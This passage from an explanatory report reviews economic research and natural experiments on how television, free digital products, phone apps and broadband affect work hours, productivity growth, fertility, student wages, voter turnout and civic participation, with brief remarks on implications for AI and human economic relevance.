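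To separate the effects of income and leisure, we need cases in which only one of them changes. Lottery wins change only income, and the Swedish winners described earlier worked somewhat less. Time diaries can also help, because Engel curves estimated from them show how much of the growth in a pastime comes from extra free time alone.

Why people are working less matters for AI. A decline in hours caused by rising incomes depends on incomes continuing to grow, but better entertainment could keep drawing people out of work even while wages stagnate.

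### Free products and the growth of the economy

Price indices miss much of modern entertainment, because people pay nothing for broadcast television, social media or most phone apps. Rachel (2022) built a growth model around such products in *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change*. The two versions of the paper, from March and November 2022, differ on whether people end up worse off.

In the model, platforms invent free products and earn money by selling advertising to other firms. People pay with their time and attention. A show or an app takes research to create but costs nothing to supply to one more user. People also like variety, so each hour of free time becomes more enjoyable as the number of products, M, grows:

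enjoyment of leisure = M^z × hours of leisure

Rachel sets z at about one third, so 3% more products make an hour of leisure about 1% more enjoyable, and people then work about 1% less. Higher wages don't change hours, because Rachel assumes preferences for which the income and substitution effects cancel exactly.

Free products appear only once the economy is large enough. Inventing a show takes the same work whether it has a thousand viewers or a million, but advertising revenue grows with the size of the whole economy. In a small economy, that revenue would pay for only a few products, too few for people to give up working time. Platforms would have no attention to sell, so none would open. As population and technology grow, advertising can pay for more products, until there are enough to draw people in. Rachel places this point around 1950, when television spread through American homes.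 In a simple check of this idea, the number of television channels in a country is more closely related to its total GDP than to its population or its income per person.

Free products then slow the growth of productivity in the rest of the economy in three ways:

1. **Less working time.** People who work fewer hours also spend fewer hours on research, and they buy less, so new products have a smaller market.
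2. **Competition for researchers.** Platforms hire people who would otherwise have invented machines, drugs or production methods.
3. **Profits shifted to platforms.** Each firm advertises to get ahead of its rivals, but when all of them do it, nobody gains customers. The money goes to the platforms, and an ordinary invention earns about 4% less, so firms have less reason to invent.

The loss of working time has the most lasting effect. In the model, long-run productivity growth depends on how fast the total amount of research time grows:

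productivity growth = (population growth + growth in hours per person) / (1 − k)

where k measures how much past inventions help with new ones. Rachel sets k at 0.5 and population growth at 1% a year. With constant hours, productivity grows by 2% a year. If hours fall by 0.4% a year, it grows by only 1.2%. Competition for researchers and lower profits can hold productivity down for decades, but they don't change its long-run growth rate.

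In the March version, Rachel estimates that free leisure products explain between a third and a half of the slowdown in productivity growth since the Second World War. In the November version, Rachel gives the figure as "up to a half" and calls the exercise illustrative. The sector that makes these products accounts for less than 1% of GDP in the model, but it can have such a large effect because millions of people can use the same product.

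These figures assume that leisure technology caused the whole decline in hours. In the November version, Rachel chooses z so that hours fall by 0.4% a year, as they have across countries, and rising wages play no part. If cheaper or better recreation caused only a quarter of the decline, as Kopytov and colleagues' estimates suggest, it would lower hours by 0.1% a year. By the formula above, this would reduce long-run productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.8. The model also predicts that the share of resources devoted to research will fall as growth slows. Rachel acknowledges that the actual share has risen for decades, and suggests that trends outside the model, such as globalization, may explain the rise.

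### Worse off, with too little entertainment

The March version compares people's wellbeing with what it would have been if free products had never appeared. People enjoy their leisure more, but their consumption grows more slowly because the economy produces fewer inventions. The extra enjoyment makes up for only about half of the lost growth in GDP, and people remain worse off for a very long time. With Rachel's numbers, the gains take 275 years to start growing faster than the losses.

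Everyone in the model chooses what is best for themselves, with no addiction or self-control problems, which a later section takes up. But a person who works an hour less slightly reduces the technology available to everyone in the future, and almost all of that loss falls on other people. Rachel finds that free products would always leave people better off if productivity growth did not depend on how much they work.

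In the same paper, Rachel uses a simpler version of the model, with fixed productivity, to show that platforms supply too few leisure products. A platform earns money from advertisers, and its revenue does not reflect how much users enjoy the product. A show that viewers love can therefore earn too little to be worth making. The November version of the paper shows that platforms would make too many products only if people barely valued them, and that subscriptions could correct the undersupply if rivals could not copy the products and other markets were competitive.

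The two results are compatible because only one of them includes the loss of future inventions. If productivity is fixed, one more good show gives pleasure to many people at little cost. But it also draws time and researchers away from inventing, which matters when productivity depends on research. Rachel suggests there may be a case for limiting leisure technology if governments do not subsidize research enough.

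The claim that people are worse off warrants caution. The November version leaves it out of its abstract, introduction and conclusion. That version also finds that a planner who cared only about people's wellbeing would divide workers between sectors differently from the market, but in the long run would let hours fall and productivity grow at the same rates. Slower growth in the model is therefore not by itself a sign that something has gone wrong.

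The loss would also shrink if AI took over research, because each hour people spent watching would then prevent fewer inventions. People would be better off in Rachel's terms, but their work would matter less to the economy, and this loss of economic relevance is what the disempowerment argument is about.

### Marriage and children

Better leisure may also compete with family life. Yanagimoto (2026), in *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, studies Japan, where the share of women aged 45–54 who had never married reached 16.4% in 2020. In a 2021 survey of single people aged 25–34, about a quarter said being able to enjoy their hobbies was a reason for staying single. Children take up even more free time. A year after a first birth, mothers had 34 fewer hours of leisure a week and fathers had 7 fewer.

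In the model, single people meet at random and marry if both expect to be better off. Couples then bargain over paid work, housework, leisure and children, and the partner with the higher wage has more say. Yanagimoto fits the model to Japan in 2019–23 and then returns three things to their 2005–09 levels: women's wages, norms about who does the housework, and the value people place on leisure.

| Change since 2005–09 | Share of the fall in marriage | Share of the fall in fertility |
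|---|---|---|
| Better leisure technology | 4.9% | 28.0% |
| Higher wages for women | about 0% | about 0% |
| Changed norms about housework | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| All three together | 21.1% | 73.1% |

In the paper's results, better leisure explains a little over a quarter of the fall in fertility and very little of the fall in marriage. Changed norms explain more of both declines, although the paper's introduction calls leisure technology the most significant factor in the fall in fertility.

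Even the 28% depends on a strong assumption. Yanagimoto does not measure the quality of leisure directly, but infers that leisure became more valuable because single men with jobs increased theirs from about 58 to 63 hours a week. Limits on overtime or a shortage of full-time work could also have increased their leisure. The model also excludes divorce and births outside marriage. Excluding such births is reasonable for Japan, where they made up only 2.4% of births in 2020, but not for most other rich countries.

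If the effect is real, it would add to the one in Rachel's model, where long-run productivity growth depends on population growth.

### What trends and models can establish

Boppart and Krusell can reproduce the long fall in working hours without any improvement in leisure, and Rachel can reproduce it without any income effect. Kopytov and colleagues include both and predict a larger fall than occurred. A close fit to the trend is therefore weak evidence for any of these explanations, especially when the author has chosen the value of a key parameter to produce that fit.

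The trends are evidence against any single-cause explanation. Hours fell before entertainment became cheap, and they fell among American men whose pay did not rise, so neither cheap entertainment nor rising pay can explain the whole decline. But when better entertainment and weaker demand for workers arrive in the same decades and affect the same people, trends cannot separate their effects.

Models are useful for tracing effects that surveys of individuals would miss, such as the inventions an economy loses when millions of people each work slightly less. They can also show how large an effect would be if their assumptions were true. But to test whether better entertainment makes people work less, researchers need cases in which it reached some places years before others, for reasons unrelated to jobs.

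## Natural experiments on work, study and wages

Most American cities got their first television station between the early 1940s and the mid-1950s, and the exact year often had little to do with local jobs. By 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had granted 107 licenses and had about 700 more applications pending. It then froze new applications until 1952 while it dealt with technical problems. A city whose application went through before the freeze could have television years before a similar city that was still waiting.

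Economists call an event like this a natural experiment. Something outside people's control determines who gets the technology first, so researchers can compare early and late places almost as if access had been assigned at random. The comparison assumes that these places would otherwise have changed in the same way. Unlike the estimates from time diaries, it doesn't require a model of how quickly people tire of a pastime.

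### Television and retirement

*Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations* (Fenton and Koenig, 2025) combines the launch dates of television stations with Social Security work histories. Suppose one city gets a station in 1949 and another in 1953. If the share of people at work falls by 1 percentage point in the first city over those years and by 0.7 points in the second, the 0.3-point difference is the estimated effect of television. A national recession would affect both cities, so it would cancel out when they are compared.

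Fenton and Koenig estimate that a station launch lowered the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, or three people in every thousand. Most of the fall came from older people retiring. A summary by the American Economic Association, *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025), reports that employment among people over 50 fell by about 0.3 points after a launch, and that the effect grew in later years. For people under 50, the estimate was about a third as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fenton and Koenig's abstract gives 0.3 points for workers of all ages, so the figure for people over 50 may be somewhat higher.

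Retirement rates rose by 0.25 percentage points, and people retired about two months earlier on average. That average could mean that one worker in twelve retired two years earlier and the rest did not change their plans. Fenton and Koenig see the earlier retirements as support for the idea that television helped turn retirement from a necessity into something people looked forward to.

It makes sense that older workers responded most. A man of 63 with a pension can live without his wage, which may already be close to the lowest he would work for (his reservation wage). A man of 35 with a mortgage and children is usually further from that point, and better evenings at home won't make him quit. He might turn down overtime, but the estimate would miss that because it covers only whether people worked at all.

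The main threat to the result is that something else happened in the early cities at about the same time. The first stations tended to go to large cities, where jobs and incomes may have changed differently. Congress also extended Social Security to many more workers in the 1950s, which may have affected retirement more in some places than in others. The FCC's freeze allows a check, because Fenton and Koenig's data set, *US Television Signal 1930-1970* (2022), includes stations whose planned launches the FCC delayed. If older people in those cities had also started to retire earlier around the planned launch date, television could not have been the reason.

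Comparing cities also misses anything that television changed everywhere at once. If programs and advertisements made retirement look more attractive across the whole country, people in cities without a station would have retired earlier too, and the estimate would be too low. The comparison would also miss the slow loss of inventions in Rachel's growth model, which affects every city alike. The estimate measures the effect of one more station, so the effect of television as a whole could be larger.

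Even so, Fenton and Koenig conclude that entertainment has affected overall trends in work less than earlier model calibrations suggest. If television had been as powerful as free products are in Rachel's model, for example, one would expect at least some sign of it among workers under 50, although these figures would not capture shorter hours among people who kept their jobs.

Aguiar and colleagues' model of video games gives one reason why television might have had a weak effect. In the model, better entertainment raises q, the value of another free hour, only when β × ε is above 1. They estimate that for young men this product is about 1.4 for television and 2.95 for computing. If the two took up equal shares of leisure, the same percentage improvement would raise q only about a fifth as much for television as for computing. Television takes up more of most people's leisure, which offsets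 part of this difference.

### Television and mothers' work

Better television seems to have raised employment in Britain. Between 2008 and 2012, Britain replaced its analogue television signal with a digital one, area by area. Households that had relied on the old signal went from 5 channels to about 40. Viewing rose by 10%, while the mix of programs stayed much the same.

*Television and the Labor Supply* (Nieto, 2025) uses the timing of the switch to study its effect on work. An earlier version (Nieto Castro, 2023) reports that employment rose in areas that had switched, mainly because more mothers took part-time jobs. Children watched more television, and their mothers spent fewer hours on housework and reported a lighter family burden.

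Nieto Castro (2020) gives more detail in seminar slides on a still earlier version. The data come from Understanding Society, a survey that has followed the members of about 40,000 British households every year since 2009. The main equation is

has a job = β × (area has switched) + area effect + year effect + personal characteristics + error

The area effect removes lasting differences among some 40,000 small areas, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. β is then the change in the probability of having a job when an area switches. The estimate was 1.3 percentage points (standard error 0.3) without personal characteristics in the equation and 0.6 points (standard error 0.2) with them. About 56% of the sample had a job, so even the smaller estimate is noticeable.

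The increase came from parents, and it was larger for those with more children and for those without a partner at home. If a mother can cook and clean while her children watch cartoons, she finishes sooner and has time for a part-time job. Television may also improve her own leisure, which by itself would make her less willing to work, but the time she saves has a larger effect. In the slides, Nieto Castro also finds that adults watched slightly more television and read slightly less, with no clear change in sleep or in how often they visited friends and family.

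The effect of better entertainment on work therefore depends on whose time it fills. A new game may reduce work if it keeps a 25-year-old at home, but it may also occupy a 9-year-old and allow a parent to work more. Studies that cover only players will miss the effect on parents.

The explanation is plausible, but the estimate is less secure. Britain was recovering from a recession during the switch, and some places recovered faster than others. Nieto Castro allowed for this by comparing areas within the same region or local authority in each year, which left the effect at 1.0 to 1.1 points before controlling for personal characteristics. But controlling for those characteristics in the main equation halves the estimate, which suggests that the people surveyed before and after the switch differed somewhat. Restricting the sample to 2009–13 lowers the estimate to 0.4 points, which is only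 weakly significant. Those years provide the most direct comparison, because some areas had switched while others had not or had only just done so.

People without a television should not have responded, so they can serve as a test. The slides give an estimate of 1.8 points for this group, but with a standard error of 3.0 and fewer than 2,000 observations, it is too imprecise to count for or against the result.

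In *Television and Academic Achievement*, Nieto Castro (2025) used the same switch and the records of all pupils in England's state schools, and found that test scores rose with the extra viewing, mainly among disadvantaged pupils. For these children, television replaced kinds of socializing that tend to go with risky behavior. The effect of an hour of television depends on what it replaces, so it can still harm a pupil who would otherwise have been studying.

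### Phones, grades and first wages

In *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence*, Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2026) linked the phone records of students at a mid-tier university in southern China to their grades, dormitory assignments and first jobs. They found that heavy app use lowered both grades and wages and spread between roommates.

The 2025 manuscript by Barwick, Chen and colleagues describes 6,430 students who entered the university from 2018 to 2020. They used phone apps for an average of 93 hours a month, including 33 hours of social media, 22 of video and 12 of games. The standard deviation was 108.5 hours a month, or about three and a half hours a day, so an increase of one standard deviation would more than double the average student's use.

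Heavy users differ from light users in many ways, and a student who is failing a course may turn to games for comfort. Barwick and colleagues therefore looked for changes in app use that were unrelated to how a student's studies were going. In September 2020 a Chinese developer released *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game that soon became the most popular in the country. About a third of the students played it. Those who had used their phones heavily before university increased their use more than others, so the researchers could test whether their grades also fell more.

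A second change came in late 2019, when the government limited online gaming for people under 18. Only 8% of the students were that young, but the average student had about four underage friends from before university, and friends often play together. Students with more such friends cut their own play more when the limits came in. The researchers used these two events to predict each student's app use, then estimated how grades and wages varied with predicted use alone. For grades, they also compared each student's results across semesters, which removes the effect of fixed traits such as ability.

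An increase of one standard deviation in app use lowered grades in required courses by 36.2% of a standard deviation and wages on graduation by 2.3%. The fall in grades is only about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, because students in the same year and major had similar averages. The fall in wages is about 125 yuan a month, compared with an average first wage of 5,377 yuan. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, are about 11% to 61% of a standard deviation for grades and about 1% to 3.7% for wages.

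These headline figures also rest on an approximation. The equations use the logarithm of hours, so each further hour matters less than the one before. Barwick and colleagues multiply the coefficients by 1.17, which is the standard deviation of hours divided by the mean. But for a student who starts at the average of 93 hours and adds one standard deviation, or 108.5 hours, the logarithm rises by only 0.77. On that basis, grades would fall by about 24% of a standard deviation and wages by about 1.5%, which are both about a third smaller than the headline effects.

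### Roommates

The university assigned students to rooms at random within each class, usually four to a room, so chance determined whether a student lived with heavy gamers. Barwick and colleagues find that when roommates' app use rose by one standard deviation, a student's own use rose by 5.8%. Most of this effect came from the roommates' behavior, and little came from their personal characteristics. The estimate for all apps is only weakly significant, but the estimate for games is larger and more precise.

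Roommates also affected grades directly, since a noisy game makes it hard to study in the same room. One standard deviation more app use by roommates lowered grades by 22.7% of a standard deviation, counting both this direct effect and the rise in the student's own use. That total is more than half the effect of the student's own use. The same increase in roommates' use lowered wages by about 1%, although this estimate too is only weakly significant.

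These spillovers are relevant to the argument that people simply choose what they like. Aguiar and colleagues treat gaming as one person's choice between work and leisure, but in a shared dormitory, part of the harm falls on a roommate who may not play.

### How phones lowered wages

Location data from the phones show that after *Genshin Impact* came out, the average student arrived at the study halls 18 minutes later and returned to the dormitory 23 minutes earlier. Lateness and absence from required classes also rose. The gaming limits led the average student to arrive 17 minutes earlier and leave 20 minutes later.

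Lower grades explain only about a third of the effect of gaming on wages. Heavy users also applied for fewer jobs, held fewer professional certificates and reported worse health. These differences may help explain the rest of the effect, but they are correlations from a voluntary survey that about a quarter of students answered.

The evidence on wages is weaker than the evidence on grades. Each student has grades from several semesters but only one first wage, so the researchers had to compare wages between different students. They controlled for entrance-exam scores, family background, earlier phone use and a measure of ability estimated from the grades, but anything these controls miss, such as ambition, could still affect both phone use and pay. Another concern is that the game came out just as students were returning from a semester away because of COVID-19, and heavy phone users may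 have found that return harder for reasons unrelated to the game. The researchers found no sign of a separate trend in gaming before the release, but the semester away left a gap in the data.

The wage result is also not an effect on labor supply. Barwick and colleagues found that graduates who used their phones more were worth less to employers, or at least appeared to be. They could not tell whether app use changed the chance of finding a job, because too few graduates were unemployed. Lower wages are another way leisure could improve faster than work. Better apps make free time more valuable, and by taking time from study, they also reduce the pay people give up when they choose free time over work. But a permanently lower wage also makes people poorer, which pushes them to work more, so their hours may hardly change.

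### China's limits on gaming

China's 2019 rules barred people under 18 from online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and allowed them 90 minutes a day on weekdays. In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to three hours a week. Players must register with an identity document, and companies have to lock out minors who reach the limit.

Barwick and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the 2019 rules reduced play among minors. University students with more underage friends played less as soon as the rules took effect, and the difference faded after about seven months as those friends turned 18. This pattern would be hard to explain if the friends had kept playing as before. But it does not show how much the minors cut back, and it is even weaker evidence about the heaviest players, who have the most reason to borrow an adult's account.

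To see what a three-hour weekly cap might do for university students, the researchers ran a simple calculation:

1. They cut every student's gaming to at most 12 hours a month. The cap affects about a third of monthly records and lowers average gaming from 12.1 hours to 8.
2. Students also play less because their roommates do, which brings the average down to 7.65 hours, a fall of 37%.
3. The wage equation gives a coefficient of 0.015 for a student's own gaming and 0.010 for roommates' gaming. Multiplying their sum by 37% gives a rise in first wages of about 0.9%.

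Barwick and colleagues note that this is about half of what an extra year of work experience adds to wages in developing countries. However, two-fifths of the gain depends on the roommate coefficient, which is only weakly significant. The calculation also assumes that students obey the cap and do something useful with the four and a half hours they save each month. If they moved to social media instead, most of the gain could disappear, because social media did about as much harm as games in the study.

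It is also unclear whether a gain for one student would be a gain for all. If employers use grades to choose among graduates from the same university, a student who stops playing can get a better job by moving ahead of classmates, but that advantage disappears if everyone stops. Wages would then rise for everyone only to the extent that students learned more.

### Comparing the effects

| Study | Change in entertainment | Outcome | Estimated effect | Who responded |
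|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and Koenig | One television station opens | Probability of working | −0.3 percentage points | Mainly people over 50; no clear effect under 50 |
| Nieto Castro | 5 channels become about 40 | Probability of working | +0.6 to +1.3 percentage points | Parents, above all mothers |
| Barwick and colleagues | One standard deviation more app use | Grades | −36.2% of a standard deviation | University students |
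| Barwick and colleagues | One standard deviation more app use | First wage | −2.3% | Graduates who found jobs |

The loss of work looks largest in the result on wages, where a standard deviation more app use, about three and a half hours a day, lowered graduates' pay by 2.3%. Across 1,000 graduates, that equals the wages of 23 of them, whereas a television station led about three in 1,000 workers to stop working. But most students never experience such a large change in app use. *Genshin Impact* did not add three and a half hours a day to the average student's phone use, so its effect on the average graduate's wage must have been far smaller than 2.3%.

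The people who responded to better entertainment mostly had a real choice about work or study. A 63-year-old can retire this year or next, a mother can decide whether to take a part-time job, and a student can decide how hard to study. Most people in mid-career have a fixed working week and bills to pay, and these studies give little sign that better entertainment changed how many of them worked.

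No natural experiment here directly tests Aguiar and colleagues' estimate that better games and computers cut young men's working hours by 2.2%. Fenton and Koenig's result for the under-50s combines people in their twenties with people in their forties, and it concerns television, which young men tire of sooner than games. The Chinese students are the right age, but the study measures their pay, not their working hours. The effect on grades was about two-thirds larger for students from wealthier families, who also spent about twice as much time on their phones. That fits the idea that people respond more to better leisure when someone else can support them, although the wealthier students may have had more study time to lose.

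A first wage is also a weak guide to the rest of a career. The gap could close within a few years if employers discover that graduates with mediocre grades are good at the job. It could also widen if a worse first job leads to a worse second one, or if heavy use continues at work. Barwick and colleagues followed students only until graduation, and the oldest students left university in 2022.

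## Natural experiments on voting and civic life

Television led some older American workers to retire sooner, and its uneven arrival also makes it possible to test its effect on voting. Turnout in the United States fell sharply after 1960, despite changes that would normally raise it. Americans were becoming richer and better educated, and such people are more likely to vote. Many legal barriers to registration had also gone. In the 1950s, some broadcasters and politicians had expected television to help by giving citizens a clearer view of public affairs.

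Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the launch dates of television stations to find out whether it had the opposite effect. The data cover votes for Congress in about 3,000 counties from 1940 onwards. In simplified form, the equation is

turnout = β × (years since the first station opened) + county effect + region-by-year effect + controls + error

The county and region-by-year effects serve the same purpose as the area and year effects in the British study of television and mothers' work, so β is the change in turnout for each additional year of television. Gentzkow expected the effect to grow gradually, because families took several years to buy sets and would not immediately forget what they knew about politics.

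Each year of television lowered turnout by 0.20 percentage points (standard error 0.05) in off-year elections, the congressional elections midway through a president's term. In presidential years the estimated fall was 0.07 points (standard error 0.04), which could be due to chance. After ten years of television, about 2 in 100 eligible voters stayed home because of it in off-year elections, and fewer than 1 in 100 in presidential years.

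The first television stations opened in large, rich cities, where voting might have changed for other reasons, but their signals also reached the countryside. Chicago's stations served both Cook County, with 4,726 people per square mile, and Newton County, Indiana, with 27. If some other change in city life had reduced voting, turnout should have fallen in Cook County but not in Newton. Gentzkow therefore compared rural counties that got television early, because they were near a big city, with rural counties that got it late, and did the same for other groups of similar counties. The estimated effect of television on turnout was negative in all 18 groups and statistically significant in 17. When the counties were grouped by population density, the estimated drop was largest in the least densely populated third.

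The timing also fits. In the late 1940s, turnout in the counties that got television early fell behind that in the later counties, and the gap mostly stopped growing once the later counties had television too.

It is much more certain that television lowered off-year turnout than how much of the national decline it caused. Outside the South, average turnout fell by 11 points in off-year elections and 13 points in presidential years between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century. In Gentzkow's preferred model, television had lowered turnout by 5.6 and 3.1 points respectively by 1970, half of the off-year decline and about a quarter of the presidential one. Other versions of the model give 4.1 to 9.5 points for off-years and 1.3 to 6.2 for presidential years. The estimates depend on whether each further year of television has a smaller effect than the one before, which cannot be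 determined from the data.

### Lost time or lost information

Lost time alone probably doesn't explain why television reduced voting. Voting takes perhaps an hour every two years, and by 1950 households with a television were already watching it for about four and a half hours a day, so they could have spared the hour. Voting also takes about as long in an off-year election as in a presidential one, yet the estimated effect on turnout was three times as large in off-years.

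Gentzkow's explanation is that television displaced the media from which people learned about politics, especially local politics. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted 15 minutes, and a local station's half-hour of news usually included 20 minutes of sport and weather. In 1950 and 1955, network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television. Newspapers covered local races for Congress at length, but a television station serving a large area could give little time to any one race.

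Radio listening fell from four hours per household per day in 1950 to just over two in 1955. Gentzkow also used a national survey from the 1952 election, when the freeze on new licenses had left many places without a television station. People in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio.

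People in counties with television also knew less about the candidates. Before the election, 26% of people who intended to vote could name a candidate for the House of Representatives, and living in a county with television lowered the chance of doing so by 25 percentage points. It had no clear effect on whether they could name a candidate for senator or governor. After the election, it lowered voters' chance of naming a candidate by an estimated 34 points for the House, 24 for the Senate and 11 for governor, though the last estimate could be due to chance.

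These numbers are too imprecise to take literally. The 95% confidence interval for the 25-point fall runs from about 2 to 47 points. The data also cover only one year, so other differences between the counties could have contributed. The ranking of the races is more informative than the size of each fall, because knowledge fell most for the most local race, which television covered least.

Television could also have reduced turnout more in off-year elections than in presidential ones by weakening people's interest in politics, without affecting what they knew. Presidential campaigns attract so much attention that people with only a mild interest in politics vote anyway.

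Gentzkow tested the information account by comparing television markets that contained different numbers of congressional districts. Stations in markets with more districts can give less time to each race. Adding about six districts made the off-year effect 18% larger and left the presidential effect unchanged. A general loss of interest should not depend on how many districts a station serves. However, the 1952 survey did not show that people in divided markets knew less about their candidates, so the explanation lacks evidence for that step.

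Gentzkow also cites two studies that help separate the effects of information from those of entertainment. During an eight-month newspaper strike in Pittsburgh in 1992, residents knew less about the House campaign than people in a similar county nearby, but just as much about the presidential race. Their television had not changed, so the missing newspapers are the likely cause. The other study found that radio raised turnout in elections for governor in the 1930s, although it was also a new form of entertainment. Radio carried more politics than television did, and people could read a newspaper while they listened.

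Time still matters in this account, because watching more left people less time to read and listen. But only the loss of hours that had kept them informed affected voting.

### State and commercial television in Norway

If lost information explains the American result, television with more political content should do less harm and might even raise turnout. Norway's state broadcaster extended its service across the country in the 1960s and 1970s, and when each place first received it depended mostly on geography. In *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout* (2016), Sørensen combined the arrival dates with four decades of municipal turnout figures and interviews from three successive election studies, and found that turnout rose where television arrived.

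Norway opened broadcasting to competition in 1981, and cable television then spread to some places sooner than others. In *The impact of commercial television on turnout and public policy*, Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018) found that turnout in municipal elections fell significantly where more homes had cable. They also found that people in those places came across less political information in the mass media, and that the effect was stronger on those who watched more.

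State and commercial television thus had opposite effects in the same country. With a single channel, a family that turned on the set for a drama might well sit through the news. Cable gave that family something else to watch at the same hour. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the programs, because state television arrived in homes that had no television, while cable mostly competed with television that people already had. The elections may also have differed in how much they depended on local news. But the number of hours people spent in front of a screen cannot by itself explain both results.

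### Entertainment television in Italy

Italy provides a test of entertainment with almost no news. Silvio Berlusconi, a businessman who later became prime minister, built the commercial network Mediaset in the early 1980s by buying local stations. It showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows, and had no news programs until 1991. The state broadcaster, RAI, mainly showed news, documentaries and educational programs. Mediaset reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990.

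Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places that received Mediaset early with places that received it a few years later. Hills block television signals, so a ridge might shield one of two nearby towns that are equally close to a transmitter. The researchers therefore calculated both the actual strength of the signal in each municipality and the strength it would have had over open ground. After controls, the signal in 1985 was unrelated to how towns voted in any national election from 1976 to 1992, which suggests that the comparison is fair.

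In the 2017 working paper by Durante and colleagues, a signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's new party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect was still about 1 point in 2008. It had disappeared by 2013, when the same towns gave 0.5 points more to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian. The two parties had different politics, but both used simple language and had a famous leader who attacked professional politicians.

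Two age groups account for the whole effect on Forza Italia. One is people who were 55 or older in 1985. They grew attached to Mediaset through its entertainment, and once it began broadcasting news, which favored Berlusconi, they were 17 percentage points more likely to get their news there. The effect in this group therefore came from biased news.

Children under 10 who grew up with a television signal one standard deviation stronger were, as adults, 12.8 percentage points less likely to say that politics interested them and 10.0 points less likely to belong to an association, party or union. They also scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower in numeracy and about a fifth of a standard deviation lower in literacy. Durante and colleagues suggest that watching television left them less time for reading and for activities with other people.

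These effects are large for a few extra years of cartoons and soap operas, and they come from one of five age groups, so that group could stand out by chance. The drop in test scores makes chance a less likely explanation because it comes from a separate survey and appears in the same age group, although the literacy result is only weakly significant.

There is no sign that entertainment television lowered turnout among Italians as a whole. In the five elections from 1994 to 2008, estimated turnout was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher in the towns with early Mediaset, but none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. In 2013 turnout was 0.5 points higher in those towns, a statistically significant difference. A fall among people who had been small children in 1985 would have been hard to see, because they were only a small part of the electorate.

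Turnout can therefore stay the same while people's interest in politics and their choice of party change. The concern is the loss of interest, because voters who follow politics less are less able to tell whether anyone they elect is serving them. Voting for a populist party is not itself a loss of influence, and many of the people who do so would say it gives them more.

### Television and associations

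In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam described a long decline in Americans' participation in clubs and other organized groups, and argued that television had played a major part. He thought news programs encouraged civic participation and entertainment discouraged it. His thesis became famous despite having little causal evidence behind it. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) notes that Putnam relied on a single study of three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s.

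Olken studied more than 600 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, where mountains leave some villages with fewer television channels than others nearby. Social life there is well organized, with an average of 179 groups per village, or one for every 15 adults, including prayer groups, neighborhood associations, school committees and savings clubs. The private channels showed soap operas, films, comedies and religious programs, and the larger ones also had daily national news.

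With each extra channel, people watched about 7 more minutes of television a day and listened to 7 more minutes of radio, probably because places with good television reception tend to have good radio reception. Olken therefore treats the 14 minutes as a joint effect. Each extra channel also reduced the number of groups in a village by about 7%, and attendance at their meetings by 11%. Savings clubs fell by 14%, while religious groups hardly changed. Visits between households also seem to have fallen slightly, so people did not make up for this by seeing more of their friends.

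The lost meetings would account for only about a tenth of the extra viewing and listening, even if meetings lasted two hours. Fourteen minutes a day adds up to about 21 hours over three months. The average adult attended about 11 meetings in that time, so a fall of 11% is little more than one meeting. People took the rest of the time from other activities, but a small change in each person's evenings was enough to reduce the number of groups noticeably.

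The share of people who said that others can generally be trusted also fell, by 3.6 percentage points for each extra channel, from an average of 25%. Olken takes this as a sign that television and radio do more than use up time. People may trust others less because they meet them less often, or because of what they see and hear in the broadcasts.

Hills could still be related to village life in some way the controls miss, so Olken ran a second test using the spread of private television across rural Indonesia after 1993. The survey questions were cruder, but the result was similar. Each new channel made people 2.4 percentage points less likely to have taken part in any group in the previous three months.

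Putnam had also argued in earlier work that places with weaker civic life are worse governed. All the villages in the Java survey were building a road with public money, and had to plan it and account for the spending at open meetings. Each extra channel lowered attendance at these meetings by about 3%. But the number of people who spoke didn't fall, and they were just as likely to raise suspicions of corruption. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate their real cost, and found no more missing money in villages with more channels, and if anything slightly less.

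Participation fell without any visible harm to how the village spent its money, so lower turnout does not necessarily mean that people have lost control of an institution. The people who stopped coming may have had little effect on decisions anyway. The result may not apply far beyond these roads, because the national program that paid for them required public meetings. A village without such rules might depend more on residents who attend by choice.

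### Broadband

Broadband is a harder case because the same connection brings news, games, films and messages from friends. Three studies use quirks of the old telephone network that gave some homes a fast connection years before others, and their results differ.

*E-lections* (Falck, Gold and Heblich, 2014) found that broadband slightly lowered turnout in Germany. The effects differed between national and local elections, which the paper linked to the internet displacing national newspapers but not local ones. This fits the American evidence on lost information.

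*Surfing Alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2014) examined how broadband affected social ties in Germany. In the 1990s the state telephone company had installed a technology in parts of the east that later turned out to be unsuitable for broadband, so many homes there had to wait for a connection. The study found no sign that broadband weakened social ties, and some signs that it strengthened them, for example through children's social activities.

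*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2022) compared British households with faster and slower connections, using the fact that a connection slows down with distance from the local telephone exchange. It found that faster connections reduced civic and political engagement, including participation in associations.

These findings concern different activities, so they conflict less than they seem to. People can arrange visits with friends online, so the internet can support friendships while reducing the time people spend on committees. The British data also run to 2017, and by then people used fast connections much more for video and social media. None of the three studies randomly assigned what people did online. Experiments that pay people to leave social media, described in the next section, come closer to that.

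### Comparing the effects on participation

The studies of television that report sizes can all be put in percentage points, though they measure different amounts of exposure.

| Study | Difference in exposure | Outcome | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow | Ten years of television | Turnout in off-year elections | −2.0 |
| Gentzkow | Ten years of television | Turnout in presidential years | −0.7 (could be chance) |
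| Durante and colleagues | Signal one standard deviation stronger | Turnout, 1994–2008 | +0.2 to +0.5 (could be chance) |
| Durante and colleagues | The same, before age 10 | Interest in politics as an adult | −12.8 |
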